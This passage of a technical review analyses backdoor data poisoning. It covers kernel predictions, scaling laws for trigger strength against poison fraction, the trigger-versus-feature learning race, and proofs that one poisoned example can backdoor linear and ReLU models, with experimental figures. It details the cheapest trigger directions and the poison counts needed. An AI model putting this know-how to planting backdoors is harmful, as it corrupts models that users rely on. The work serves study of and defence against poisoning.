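At the strongest penalty, the attack almost failed after 90 passes through the data but mostly succeeded after 450. The penalty apparently slowed the learning of the backdoor more than it prevented it. The longer run also gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as a weaker penalty did after 90 passes, so the extra training mostly undid the stronger penalty's benefit. At the weaker penalties, longer training brought some improvement, raising clean accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3% at an attack success rate of 82%. Granziol also found that attacks could succeed before they became visible in the curvature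 of the loss.

### What the neural tangent kernel predicted

Hayase and Oh had tested a kernel model of poisoning on real networks four years earlier. They used the neural tangent kernel, which treats two inputs as similar if the same small changes to the weights would change the network's output on both. For an infinitely wide network in lazy training, this kernel exactly predicts the result of training with the squared loss. For a real network, the prediction is only approximate.

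They trained a 34-layer network to distinguish trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, with faint stripes as the trigger. They then searched by computer for the poisoned images that the kernel predicted would have the largest effect. The table compares the kernel's predictions with the attack success rates of real networks, and includes results for ordinary poisoned images. Without poison, the attack success rate was 5.5%.

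| Poison count | Kernel prediction | Real network, same images | Real network, ordinary poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

As the kernel predicted, some poisoned images were far more effective than others. It took about 300 ordinary images to match 30 of the selected ones. But the kernel greatly overestimated the effect of one or three images. Part of the error probably came from the search, which tends to select images whose effect the kernel overestimates.

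The attack's success also depended on the kernel. With the neural tangent kernel, one poisoned image gave a 100% success rate on the images used in the search. With the Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls off exponentially with distance, ten poisoned images gave only 11%. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases.

Hayase and Oh explained the difference with an artificial dataset of two long parallel rows of points, one for each class, and one poisoned point near the middle of one row. Under the Laplace kernel, the ratio a in the update formula fell to almost zero along the row. The poison had almost no influence more than ten units away, and the trigger changed the label of only one test point. Under the neural tangent kernel, the ratio stayed high and the trigger worked on every point.

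They suggest that real networks are vulnerable for the same reason, but this example used the kernel of an infinitely wide network, which was a poor guide to the real one. Selecting ten poisoned images with that kernel for the truck and deer task gave an attack success rate of 23.1% on the real network, barely better than with ordinary poison. A kernel calculated from the real network's random starting weights gave 11.3%. The 72.1% in the table came from a kernel calculated after the network had trained on clean data and its hidden layers had learned to recognise features of trucks and deer.

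## When the hidden layer is trained

Training the hidden layer can greatly reduce the trigger strength an attacker needs, because hidden units can align with the trigger and respond to it far more than to clean inputs. In a simple model that Seddik and Seddik solved exactly, if the features are fixed, the required strength grows like π^(−1/2) as the poison fraction π falls. If the model learns the features, it grows only like π^(−1/4). This second exponent depends on the kind of unit they chose, and it does not match experiments with ordinary networks well.

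### A neuron with one learned feature

The training data form three Gaussian clusters with the same covariance Σ. Clean inputs of the source class have mean μ and label +1, and clean inputs of the target class have mean −μ and label −1. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds the trigger αv to each input and changes its label to −1, which creates the third cluster, with mean μ + αv.

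Here π is the fraction of one class that is poisoned. The two classes are the same size, so π = 0.01 means that 0.5% of the whole training set is poisoned.

The model is a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic term:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The model predicts the target class when f(x) is negative. The vector u is the feature direction, and β controls how strongly the neuron uses the square of that feature. Training minimises the squared loss.

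Seddik and Seddik measure everything in units of the clean data's standard deviation, which leaves two main quantities. S is the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between the classes, and the clean accuracy is Φ(S), or 93% for S = 1.5. T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) converts the trigger strength into the same units, so a trigger of strength α moves an input by A = αT standard deviations. The main results are for a trigger that, in these units, is at right angles to the difference between the classes.

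Without poison, the class means are μ and −μ, so (u·x)² has the same distribution in both classes. The quadratic term therefore carries no information about the label, and training sets β to zero. The poisoned cluster breaks this symmetry because its inputs lie far out in the trigger's direction, which makes (u·x)² large whenever u overlaps with v. These inputs all have the label −1, so training makes β negative, and large values of (u·x)² then push the neuron's output toward the target class.

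The size of β depends on the overlap h = u·v. If u is at right angles to the difference between the classes, then for small π

β ≈ −π(αh)² × (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)).

In this case β grows with the square of the overlap, although Seddik and Seddik describe it as proportional to h. In their general formula, h is a factor of the whole expression, so a feature with no overlap gets no weight.

A squared feature also has the same value for v and −v. When the poison is rare and the trigger is strong, the linear response to the trigger is negligible, so subtracting the trigger from an input should work as well as adding it. With a linear classifier, subtracting the trigger would push the input further into its true class.

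### Why a fixed random feature misses the trigger

In d dimensions, the squared cosines between the trigger and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to be any of them, so its squared cosine with the trigger averages 1/d. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, the typical cosine is about 0.036, or 1/28, so the neuron responds as if the trigger were 28 times weaker. The quadratic term's effect on a triggered input scales with the fourth power of the cosine, so it is about 600,000 times smaller than with a perfectly aligned feature. A neuron with a fixed random feature is therefore almost exactly a linear classifier.

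A feature can be useful without aligning perfectly. Seddik and Seddik show that the quadratic term matters more than the linear one once h exceeds about π^(1/4) times its maximum, which is 32% of the maximum at π = 0.01 and 10% at π = 0.0001. A random direction in 784 dimensions would exceed this threshold only if π were below about two in a million.

A real hidden layer has many units, and together they might detect what one of them misses. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied how well a network can learn a quadratic function from clean Gaussian data when its number of units N is proportional to d. If the function is the square of the input's component along a single direction, like the trigger detector, a layer of fixed random units with no preferred direction explains only about 1/d of the function's variance, even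 when N/d is very large.

Lazy training gives a different result because it lets every hidden weight move slightly. With N hidden units that square their input and d input dimensions, it leaves about (1 − N/d)² of the variance unexplained, and this falls to zero once N reaches d. In 784 dimensions, 392 units would miss a quarter of the variance and 784 would miss none. Seddik and Seddik's grouping of lazy networks with linear classifiers holds only when the hidden layer is truly fixed or fairly narrow. A wide lazy network can represent the quadratic detector, though it has to fit Nd hidden weights, which is more than 600,000 with 784 units. A fully trained network fits the most important directions first, so in principle one unit is enough for one trigger.

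### Deriving the two laws

Both laws follow from the formula derived earlier for a linear classifier. If a feature has variance s² on clean inputs and responds to the trigger with strength r, training closes the share

φr² / (s² + φr²)

of the gap between the clean model's score and the false label, where φ is the poison fraction of the whole training set. Here φ = π/2.

With fixed features, the model can only use the input's position along the trigger. That position has variance 1 on clean inputs, and the trigger changes it by A, so the share is

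πA² / (2 + πA²).

With a learned feature, the model can use the square of that position. The square has variance 2 on clean inputs, and a strong trigger raises it by about A², so the share is

πA⁴ / (4 + πA⁴).

A given success rate requires a given share of the gap, so the attacker has to keep πA² constant with fixed features and πA⁴ constant with a learned one. The required trigger strength is therefore α ∝ π^−1/2 in the first case and α ∝ π^−1/4 in the second. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong with fixed features but only 3.2 times as strong with a learned one.

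With S = 1.5 and T = 1, clean inputs of the source class have an average score of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.46. A target success rate of 90% means that 90% of triggered inputs must score below zero, so their average has to fall to −0.59. The false label is −1, so training has to close 76% of the gap from 0.69 to −1. This requires πA² = 6.3 or πA⁴ = 12.6.

| Poisoned share of source class, π | Share of whole training set | Strength needed, fixed features | Strength needed, learned feature |
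|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 251 | 19 |

These figures assume that the poison is very rare and the trigger very strong. The approximation is good for fixed features even at π = 0.01, but it overestimates the attack's success rate for the learned feature. Squaring the position also magnifies its random variation, so triggered inputs receive widely varying scores. By the exact formula, a trigger of strength 6 succeeds about 80% of the time at π = 0.01, and reaching 90% takes a strength of about 8. Feature learning then reduces the required strength by a factor of three instead of four. The approximation is much closer at π = 0.0001, where a trigger of strength 19 succeeds about 89% of the time.

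### How the exponent depends on the unit

The exponent is 1/4 because the feature's response to the trigger is proportional to A². By the same reasoning, a response proportional to A³ would give π^−1/6. A ReLU unit with a threshold can do better than either, because clean inputs rarely activate it.

This new, unpublished calculation replaces the quadratic term with a unit that outputs max(0, t − 3.5), where t is the input's position along the trigger in standard deviations. Only about one clean input in 4,300 activates the unit, so its average squared output on clean inputs is 0.000028. With S = 1.5 and π = 0.0001, a trigger of strength 7 succeeds about 90% of the time, whereas the quadratic unit needs a strength of 19. If the threshold rises as the poison becomes rarer, the required strength grows only about as fast as √(2 ln(1/π)), which is slower than any power of 1/π.

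This example assumes unlimited data and again uses a hand-set feature, but it shows that the π^−1/4 law describes quadratic units and does not limit feature learning in general. Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result may help explain why poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, but the law only relates trigger strength to poison fraction.

### The cheapest trigger directions

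A trigger must be stronger in a direction where the data vary widely. Seddik and Seddik write that it can be weaker there, which contradicts their own formula. If v is an eigenvector of Σ with standard deviation σ, then T = 1/σ. The required strength is proportional to 1/T in both laws, so it is proportional to σ. At π = 0.01 and with the learned feature, the attacker needs a strength of 12 if σ is 2 but only 3 if σ is 0.5.

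The corrected version agrees with the results of Flynn and colleagues and Wang and colleagues on low-variance directions. The mistake also affects how to read Seddik and Seddik's image tests. Those tests used the direction of greatest variance as the trigger, which is the hardest direction for the attacker for a given trigger length.

### Why success levels off

In this model, a stronger trigger always raises the success rate, but the rate levels off below 100%. As α grows, the average score of triggered inputs approaches −1, the value of the false label. The scores vary around that average, and some remain positive because those inputs strongly resemble their true class. For rare poison, the limit is Φ((1 + S²)/S), or 98.5% for S = 1.5. This limit is the same for fixed and learned features, so feature learning only lets the attacker approach it with a weaker trigger.

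There is no peak like the one Flynn and colleagues found, because the test trigger here grows along with the training trigger.

The attack barely changes overall clean accuracy, because its effects on the two classes almost cancel. Some source inputs near the boundary are now classified as the target class, and about as many target inputs stop being misclassified. For S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points in the source class and rises by the same amount in the target class. Seddik and Seddik conclude that a defender has no first-order change to detect, which is true of overall accuracy but not of accuracy within each class. Even so, a change of 0.28 points would be hard to notice in practice.

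### Tests on synthetic and image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on artificial data and on pairs of classes from three image datasets: handwritten threes and eights from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They found the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90% at values of π from 0.01 to 0.36. On all four datasets, the required strength scaled as π raised to a power close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron.

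These tests are weaker evidence about images than they appear. For each pair of classes, Seddik and Seddik estimated the means and covariance, then drew 10,000 artificial points from a Gaussian distribution with those values. The tests therefore check whether the formulas work on Gaussian data with realistic covariances, and leave out everything else about the images. They also do not cover the very small fractions where the two laws differ most.

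The largest reported difference is on MNIST. At π = 0.01 and strength 1, the attack success rate was 97% for the quadratic neuron and 15% for the linear model. The quadratic neuron's clean accuracy was 97%, and the linear model's was 85%. The linear model's 15% attack success rate is just its error rate on clean data, so the poison had no visible effect on it.

The difference in clean accuracy is a problem for the comparison, because the theory predicts no difference when poison is rare. The 97% success rate is also much higher than the theory predicts. The linear model's success rates at strengths 3 and 5 were 28% and 59%, which imply a T of about 2. With that T and a clean accuracy of 97%, the formula for a learned feature gives a success rate of about 5% at strength 1. Some other difference between the two models probably contributed to the result.

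The artificial data give a fairer comparison because both models had a clean accuracy of 93%. At π = 0.05 and strength 3, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with the learned feature and 43% with the linear model. Seddik and Seddik also trained the same neural network with frozen features and with learned ones. On all four datasets, the network with learned features needed a weaker trigger than the one with frozen features at every poison fraction. This supports the general claim but does not confirm the exponents.

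### Whether training finds the trigger

Seddik and Seddik set u by hand in their main analysis. In the separate test mentioned earlier, gradient descent determined u, with π = 0.1 and S = 1.5. The overlap between u and the trigger fell from 95% of the maximum at A = 4 to 64% at A = 16, but the success rate was always within 3 percentage points of the best any direction could give.

This is encouraging for the theory, but 10% of a class is a lot of poison. At that fraction, the quadratic term overtakes the linear one at an overlap of about 56%, so 64% is only just enough. The test also used the exact average loss over unlimited data. In a real training set of 10,000 examples, π = 0.0001 would mean half a poisoned example on average. With so little poison, training could respond to accidental patterns or memorise individual images instead of finding the trigger. A model with one unit and unlimited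 data cannot show either effect.

### A race between the trigger and the class features

Li and Liu analysed how gradient descent turns hidden units towards the trigger. In their model, an image consists of many patches. One patch contains one of K perpendicular features of length 1, which indicates the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker replaces one of the noise patches with the trigger v and changes the label.

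The network has one hidden layer of filters and applies each filter to every patch. Training changes the filters but not the output weights, which are all 1. For small inputs z, a filter outputs z³/3, so its slope is z². A filter that already responds slightly to a pattern therefore learns it faster than one that does not.

Let g be a filter's response to the trigger, and let φ be the poison fraction of the whole training set. Early in training, and leaving out constants, g grows at the rate

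φ‖v‖²g².

The rate increases with g, so the response grows slowly at first and then shoots up. Solving the equation shows that this happens after a time of about 1/(φ‖v‖²g₀), where g₀ is the initial response. For random starting weights of typical size σ₀, g₀ is about σ₀‖v‖, so the time to learn the trigger is about

1 / (φ‖v‖³σ₀).

Each class feature has length 1 and appears in 1/K of the images, so by the same calculation the network takes a time of K/σ₀ to learn it. The network learns the trigger first if φ‖v‖³ is greater than 1/K. With 20 class features and a poison fraction of 0.5%, the trigger has to be more than 2.2 times as long as a class feature. If the classes have more features, each one is rarer, so the network can learn a shorter trigger first.

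Learning the trigger before the class features is not enough, because the network goes on to learn the class features as well. On a poisoned image, the true class feature then pushes the prediction towards the correct label and away from the false one. The loss on that image stays high until the trigger's effect is stronger than the class feature's, so training keeps strengthening the response to the trigger. This explains more precisely why false labels make a backdoor much easier to learn, as Turner and colleagues found.

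### The conditions of the theorem

Li and Liu proved that clean accuracy and the attack success rate both approach 100% under these main conditions:

- The trigger is at right angles to every class feature.
- The poison count is at least some constant, but the poison fraction shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.
- The trigger is at least about as long as a class feature and no longer than the typical noise.
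- φ‖v‖² is much greater than 1/K.

The last condition is stricter than the estimate from the race, so the theorem covers only triggers that the network learns before the class features. In the example with 20 features, the condition requires a trigger much more than 3.2 times as long as a class feature. As a law for trigger strength, it gives φ^−1/2, the same exponent as Seddik and Seddik's law for fixed features, even though this network learns its features. The race alone gives φ^−1/3. These exponents do not contradict the π^−1/4 law, because Li and Liu's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

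The theorem also requires an extremely large network. Each patch must have far more dimensions than the square of the number of training images, so 10,000 images would need patches with far more than 100 million dimensions. A filter in LeNet-5, the small convolutional network that Li and Liu trained on digits, covers 25 pixels in a five-by-five square.

### Early learning in real networks

Li and Liu found the predicted head start in a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. In the first five passes through the data, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and poisoned images produced larger gradients.

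*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) provides related evidence from eight attacks. The study added a shortcut branch to a network and compared the gradients in its two branches, which were about equal at the start. Within six passes, the shortcut's gradients had become much larger than the other branch's on poisoned images but remained about equal to them on clean ones. The researchers attribute this to the trigger being the same in every poisoned image, which makes its gradients add up. Ordinary networks may not show such a large effect, because the shortcut branch was added to capture the backdoor.

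### Poison count, fraction and strength in Li and Liu's experiments

Li and Liu also varied the size of the training set and the poison fraction, using zeros and fives from MNIST and airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10. They noted that larger training sets needed a smaller poison fraction. The pattern is simpler when their results are sorted by poison count. The following success rates are for a patch trigger.

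| Dataset | Poison count | 2,000 training images | 4,000 training images | 8,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| MNIST | 160 | 3.0% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 160 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With either 4,000 or 8,000 digit images, 80 poisoned images were too few and 160 were enough, even though the same number made up twice the fraction of the smaller set. The smallest digit set was an exception, since even 200 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 69%. On CIFAR-10, 80 poisoned images worked better in smaller sets, where they made up a larger fraction.

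The race formula may explain why the poison count matters so much. The number of updates needed to learn the trigger is proportional to 1/φ, which is the size of the training set divided by the poison count. Li and Liu trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so if each update uses a batch of fixed size, the number of updates they ran is also proportional to the size of the training set. The size then cancels, and whether the network learns the trigger in time depends on the poison count. This argument extends the theory, because the theorem assumes that every update uses the whole training set.

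The experiments with weaker triggers fit the theory less well. Li and Liu trained on 6,000 images and weakened the trigger by blending the patch with the pixels beneath it. On the digits, a full-strength patch on 2% of the images gave a success rate of 85%, while a half-strength patch had to be on 6% of the images to reach 88%. On CIFAR-10, a full-strength patch on 2% of the images and a quarter-strength patch on 8% both gave 90%.

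| Change in strength | Extra poison in the experiment | Law for fixed features | Race formula | Law for a learned quadratic feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (MNIST) | 3 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| Quarter (CIFAR-10) | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |

In these networks, weakening the trigger raised the required amount of poison much less steeply than the π^−1/4 law predicts. An attacker with less poison would therefore have to strengthen the trigger more than the law implies. On CIFAR-10, halving the poison would mean roughly doubling the trigger strength.

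The comparison is rough, because Li and Liu tested poison fractions in steps of one percentage point, and both of Seddik and Seddik's laws apply to very rare poison. The digit images also differ from Seddik and Seddik's model, because the patch may cover pixels that are always black. If it does, even a very faint patch should work with unlimited training. The quarter-strength patch still failed on the digits with 10% poison, probably because 80 passes were too few for the network to learn such a weak signal.

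## When one poisoned example is enough

A single poisoned example can give a linear model a backdoor that works on every input, if the example is long enough as a vector. Peinemann and colleagues proved this in August 2025 and later extended the proof to ReLU networks. The required length often far exceeds that of any valid input, unless clean inputs do not vary at all in the trigger's direction. The proof for ReLU networks also requires layers far wider than any in use.

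### What the attacker knows

Peinemann and colleagues conjecture that an attacker with limited knowledge can backdoor any machine-learning model with one poisoned example, so that the trigger always works and predictions on clean inputs hardly worsen. They call this the one-poison hypothesis. The error bounds of Wang and colleagues cannot settle it because they are useless when the poisoned fraction is so small.

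The attacker in the proofs never sees the training data. They know the type of model, the training method, the number of clean examples, the greatest length of a clean input, the strength of the ridge penalty and a limit on the model's outputs. In regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, the attacker can also query the trained model to find out how strong a trigger each input needs.

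In the first version of the paper, the attacker chose a direction and needed different knowledge, namely the mean and variance of the total distance that the clean examples extend along it. One step also used the variance where the inequality needs the standard deviation, an error that is easy to fix. The later version avoids the issue by drawing the direction at random.

An earlier proof, in Hoang's *The poison of dimensionality* (2024), shows that an attacker with complete knowledge of the training data can use one example to turn a linear or logistic regression into any model they like. Training ends where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. The attacker therefore picks a target model, adds up the honest examples' gradients at that model, and constructs one more example whose gradient cancels their sum.

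Suppose ten honest examples all have input 1 and label 1, and the model predicts wx. Training gives w = 1, but the attacker wants w = 2. At w = 2, each honest example has an error of 1, so their gradients add up to 10. A poisoned example with input −10 and label −21 also has an error of 1 at w = 2, and its gradient is −10. The eleven gradients sum to zero, so training now ends at w = 2.

The attacker needs the honest data to calculate the 10. Peinemann and colleagues' attacker controls the model's response in only one direction, so knowing an upper limit on the honest examples' influence in that direction is enough.

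### The proof for linear classifiers

The classifier gives an input x the score f·x. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and C sets how much errors matter relative to the ridge penalty. The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero for an example whose score is on the right side of zero by at least 1, and only examples short of that pull on the weights.

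The attacker adds one vector of length r in a random direction, with the label +1. In high dimensions, this vector is nearly orthogonal to every clean example. Let τ be the largest absolute cosine between the poison and any of the n clean training examples, and let R be the length of the longest clean example.

Suppose training ended with the poison's score below 1. Moving the weights slightly towards the poison would then have three effects, each in proportion to the size of the move:

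- The poison's loss would fall at a rate of Cr².
- The clean examples' losses would rise at a rate of at most CnτRr.
- The ridge penalty would rise at a rate below 1.

If the fall is larger than the two rises together, the total loss goes down, so training could not have ended there. The poison's own effect grows with r² and the clean examples' effect only with r, so a long enough poison always outweighs them. Solving for r gives the condition

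r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The trigger is a multiple of the poison. If no clean input scores below −B, adding B times the poison to any clean input raises its score to at least zero, which puts it in the attacker's class.

With n = 10,000, τ = 0.01 and R = C = 1, the condition is r > 100.01, so the poison has to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean example. If B is 3, the trigger has to be 300 times as long.

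### Whether so long an input is valid

A cosine as small as 0.01 requires very many dimensions. The following values of τ are new calculations for 10,000 clean examples. For each value, there is a 95% chance that no example's cosine exceeds it.

| Input | Dimensions | Largest cosine τ | Required length, as a multiple of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit image | 784 | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| Small colour photograph | 3,072 | 0.08 | 820 |
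| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.012 | 120 |
| Larger input | 208,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

The theorem requires a poison longer than any valid image. If the clean images have a length of 9, the poison must have a length of more than 14,000, but a digit image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most √784 = 28. A random direction also has negative values in about half of its coordinates, and pixel values cannot be negative.

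The length that the theorem requires of a single poisoned example also grows with the number of clean examples. For the larger photographs, it rises from about 120 times R with 10,000 clean examples to about 14,000 times R with a million.

However, the bound is very conservative because it assumes that every clean example pulls against the poison with the largest possible cosine. Only examples with a hinge loss above zero pull against it. If 500 out of 10,000 did, a length of 5.2 would be enough instead of 100.

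For the squared loss, the exact update formula for kernel models gives a more precise figure. In 208,000 dimensions, 10,000 clean examples can account for only about 5% of a random vector's squared length, so nearly all of the poison lies in directions the clean examples don't use. With C = 1, training on a poison three times as long as a clean example would move the model's prediction about 94% of the way to the poison's label.

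The proof also relies on there being no limit to how hard one example can pull on the weights. Hoang notes that restricting the allowed inputs prevents a single poison from taking complete control. Clipping has a similar effect because it shortens any gradient above a fixed length, which limits the poison's pull. Together, 10,000 clean examples whose gradients have cosines of up to 0.01 with the poison's could then pull 100 times as hard in the same direction.

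Several poisoned examples can make up for this if their gradients all point the same way. In D dimensions, the cosine between a random honest gradient and the attacker's direction is typically only 1/√D, so P poisoned examples can outweigh H honest ones if P is well above H/√D. For 10,000 honest examples in 208,000 dimensions, H/√D is about 22. Hoang proved a result of this form for training with clipped gradients, but it requires P to be at least 13H/√D and the honest examples to far outnumber the dimensions.

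### A direction that clean inputs never use

If clean inputs are all zero in some direction and the attacker knows it, τ is zero and the condition shrinks to

r > 1/√C.

With C = 1, any length above 1 is enough, however many clean examples there are. The dark corner of the digit images provides such directions. For a two-class linear classifier, a single image that is black except for the white three-by-three square is a valid image and has length 3, so it meets the condition.

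Unlike the single poisoned image in the kernel analysis, this poison contains only the trigger, so the model has nothing else to memorise.

The poisoned classifier makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as one trained without the poison. This is because its weights f can be split into a part along the poison and a part at right angles to it, and the squared length of f is the sum of the two parts' squared lengths. The clean examples' losses depend only on the second part, and the poison's loss depends only on the first. Training therefore solves a separate problem for each part, and the problem for the second part is the same as it would be without the poison.

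The first part does not change the score of any input that is zero in the poison's direction. If new clean inputs are also zero in that direction, no test on clean inputs can reveal the backdoor. The same argument works for linear regression with the squared loss.

Manoj and Blum's bound of about 7,900 poisoned images has to cover every zero-error classifier, whereas the ridge penalty leaves only one best classifier.

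A longer poison is not better for the attacker in this case. Training gives the unused direction a weight of 1/r, the smallest that brings the poison's score to 1. After training on the white square, the weight is 1/3, so a white square on a test image raises its score by only 1, and an image with a score of −2 would keep its correct label. If the training poison were instead a grey square of length just over 1, the weight would be almost 1, and a white square on a test image would raise its score by almost 3. Flynn and colleagues found the same kind of decline for strong training triggers. Peinemann and colleagues avoid it by letting the attacker make the test trigger as strong as necessary.

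If clean inputs extend even slightly along the poison's direction, the poison can change clean predictions. Adapting Wang and colleagues' method, Peinemann and colleagues proved that the error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the error on the poisoned mixture. With n = 10,000 examples, that factor is 1.0001, but the bound is useful only if the model does well on the mixture. A direct calculation is more reassuring. With r = 100 and a poison score of 1, the weight along the poison is 0.01. Clean training inputs extend at most 0.01 in that direction, so this weight changes their scores by at most 0.0001.

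### Lengths and angles in a ReLU network

The proof for networks follows the same plan, but the poison now affects the output through hidden layers, so Peinemann and colleagues had to track lengths and angles from one layer to the next. They write each layer's weights as G + V, where G is the random starting matrix and V is the change made by training.

For the random part, they rely on results by Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*. A wide random ReLU layer roughly halves the squared length of every input, because the negative values it removes account for half of the total on average. If two inputs are at an angle θ, the cosine between the layer's outputs is approximately

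cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in the companion result on distances. Distances shrink most between inputs at large angles, not small angles as Giryes and colleagues had concluded. The formula for angles is correct, and the poisoning proof uses only that formula and the result on lengths.

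The linear proof relied on the poison being nearly at right angles to all the clean examples. The angle formula shows that a single random ReLU layer destroys this property, however many dimensions the input has, which is a serious difficulty for the attack. Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0 before the first layer and 1/π, or 0.32, after it. The cosine rises to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after the second, third and fourth layers.

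### The width and depth conditions

These approximations hold for all inputs at once only if the layer is wide enough. The required width is of the order of

δ⁻⁴ω⁴

where δ is the permitted error in squared length and ω is the Gaussian mean width of the set of inputs. To find ω, draw a vector with independent standard normal coordinates, multiply the set's extent in that direction by the vector's length, and average over many draws. A single point has a mean width of 0. A solid ball of radius 1 in d dimensions has a mean width of about 2√d, which is 56 for d = 784.

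Real data usually fill much less of the space than a ball does. For a mixture of L Gaussian clusters with k dimensions each, Giryes and colleagues give a mean width ω of the order of √(k + log L). With ten clusters of 20 dimensions, that is about 4.7, and ω⁴ is about 500.

Even so, the layer must be far wider than the first dense layer in Gu and colleagues' digit network, which has 512 units. The theorem allows an error of 15δ/(β² − 2δ) in each cosine, where β, the length of the shortest input, is below 1. To keep the error to 0.1 when β is close to 1, δ has to be about 0.0066. The layer then needs roughly 270 billion units, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

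The problem gets worse with depth because each layer halves the squared length of its inputs. The next layer then needs half the δ for the same accuracy in angles, and since the required width scales as δ⁻⁴, that layer must be 16 times as wide. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the mean width barely grows from layer to layer if training changes the weights little, but their bound does not guarantee that it shrinks enough to compensate.

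### How training raises the poison's prediction

The proof then follows training as a continuous process, which is the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The poison has the label 1, and the aim is to bring its prediction above 1 − φ, where φ is a number between 0 and 1. As long as the prediction is lower, it rises at a rate of at least

(1 − φ)(ar − b)² − cr − d

provided that ar is larger than b. The factor a is the share of the poison's length that survives all the hidden layers, and b collects the errors in length along the way. The terms c and d limit the combined pull of the clean examples. As in the linear case, the poison's own pull grows with r² and the opposing pull only with r.

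The first factor should be φ instead of 1 − φ, because the proof only establishes that the poison's error is at least φ. The two are equal at φ = 0.5. For a target of 0.9, φ is 0.1, and the correction makes the required length about nine times as large when the clean pull dominates. The argument still works with the corrected factor.

A new calculation gives the length the poison needs in a favourable case, with one hidden layer, no approximation errors, φ = 0.5, and clean inputs and errors of size at most 1. With 10,000 clean examples, the condition still requires a length of at least 6,400, which is 64 times the figure for the linear classifier at τ = 0.01. Extra input dimensions do not reduce this length, because the cosine after the first layer is 0.32 however many there are.

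To use the backdoor, the attacker again adds a large multiple α of the poison p to a clean input x. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the output on x + αp is α times the output on p + x/α. As α grows, x/α shrinks towards zero and the output takes the sign it has on the poison alone.

The α needed depends on how sensitive the network is. For example, if the network outputs 0.5 on the poison, the clean input has length 1, and a change of length 1 in the input shifts the output by at most 10, then any α above 20 is enough. The trigger is then more than 20 times as long as the poison, which is already thousands of times as long as the clean inputs.

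### Conditions that the poison and the training must meet

The network theorem requires the inputs to each layer to have length below 1, but it applies the result on lengths to a far longer poison. If the network has no biases, this can be fixed by applying the result to a shortened copy of the poison and then scaling the copy back up, which scales every layer's output by the same factor, r. But the errors also grow by r, so b becomes br and the argument works only if b is smaller than a.

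If training leaves the hidden weights unchanged, b is smaller than a in a network with three hidden layers when δ is below 0.026. With ten hidden layers, δ has to be below 0.00009, so the required width is more than 10¹⁶ times ω⁴.

The theorem holds only if the change training makes to each layer's weights stretches no input by more than a factor ε. If ε reaches 0.71, the guaranteed share of the poison's length falls to zero. The condition on angles is stricter. A change of size ε can alter a cosine by about 5.7ε, so keeping that error within 0.1 requires an ε of only about 0.018. The theorem therefore describes something close to lazy training and gives little information about networks that learn new features.

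The theorem also assumes that prediction errors stay below a fixed limit throughout training, and that the attacker knows this limit in advance. The limit is hard to guarantee in practice when the poisoned input's length, r, is very large. In a linear model with half the squared error as its loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times r² exceeds 2. For r = 100, the learning rate must be below 0.0002. The continuous process in the proof avoids this problem because its steps are infinitely small.

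Most networks do have biases, but these matter less as the input gets longer. Normalisation is a bigger obstacle, because a network that first rescales every input to a standard length removes the difference in length that the whole argument depends on.

### Experiments

The first version of the paper tested linear models on four datasets. Two were for regression, predicting the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings and the age of abalone from their size and weight, and two were for classification, detecting spam emails and phishing websites. The researchers used half of each dataset for training, added one poisoned example and repeated the test with five random splits. The table gives the averages for classification.

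| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, one poison | Attack success, no poison | Attack success, one poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 82.9% | 81.8% | 18.3% | 100% |
| Phishing | 92.5% | 92.4% | 0.02% | 100% |

In the Parkinson's task, the mean squared error on clean inputs rose only from 0.165 to 0.166. On triggered inputs, the error relative to the attacker's value fell from 3.85 to zero.

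The 18.3% success rate without poison has a standard deviation of 36.65 percentage points. Those figures match one run in which the trigger worked on about 92% of emails and four in which it never worked. A trigger this strong can apparently change an unpoisoned model's predictions if the model happens to have some weight in the right direction.

The poisons were extreme outliers. Their length was 10 in the classification tasks. In the trigger's direction, that is about 58 standard deviations for the phishing data and 500 for the spam data, but it is still shorter than the theorem requires. If the phishing data follow a bell curve in that direction, even the first version's bound requires a length of about 140 for 1,000 training examples. The researchers also gave the attacker more help than the theory assumes by calculating the direction of least variance from the dataset itself.

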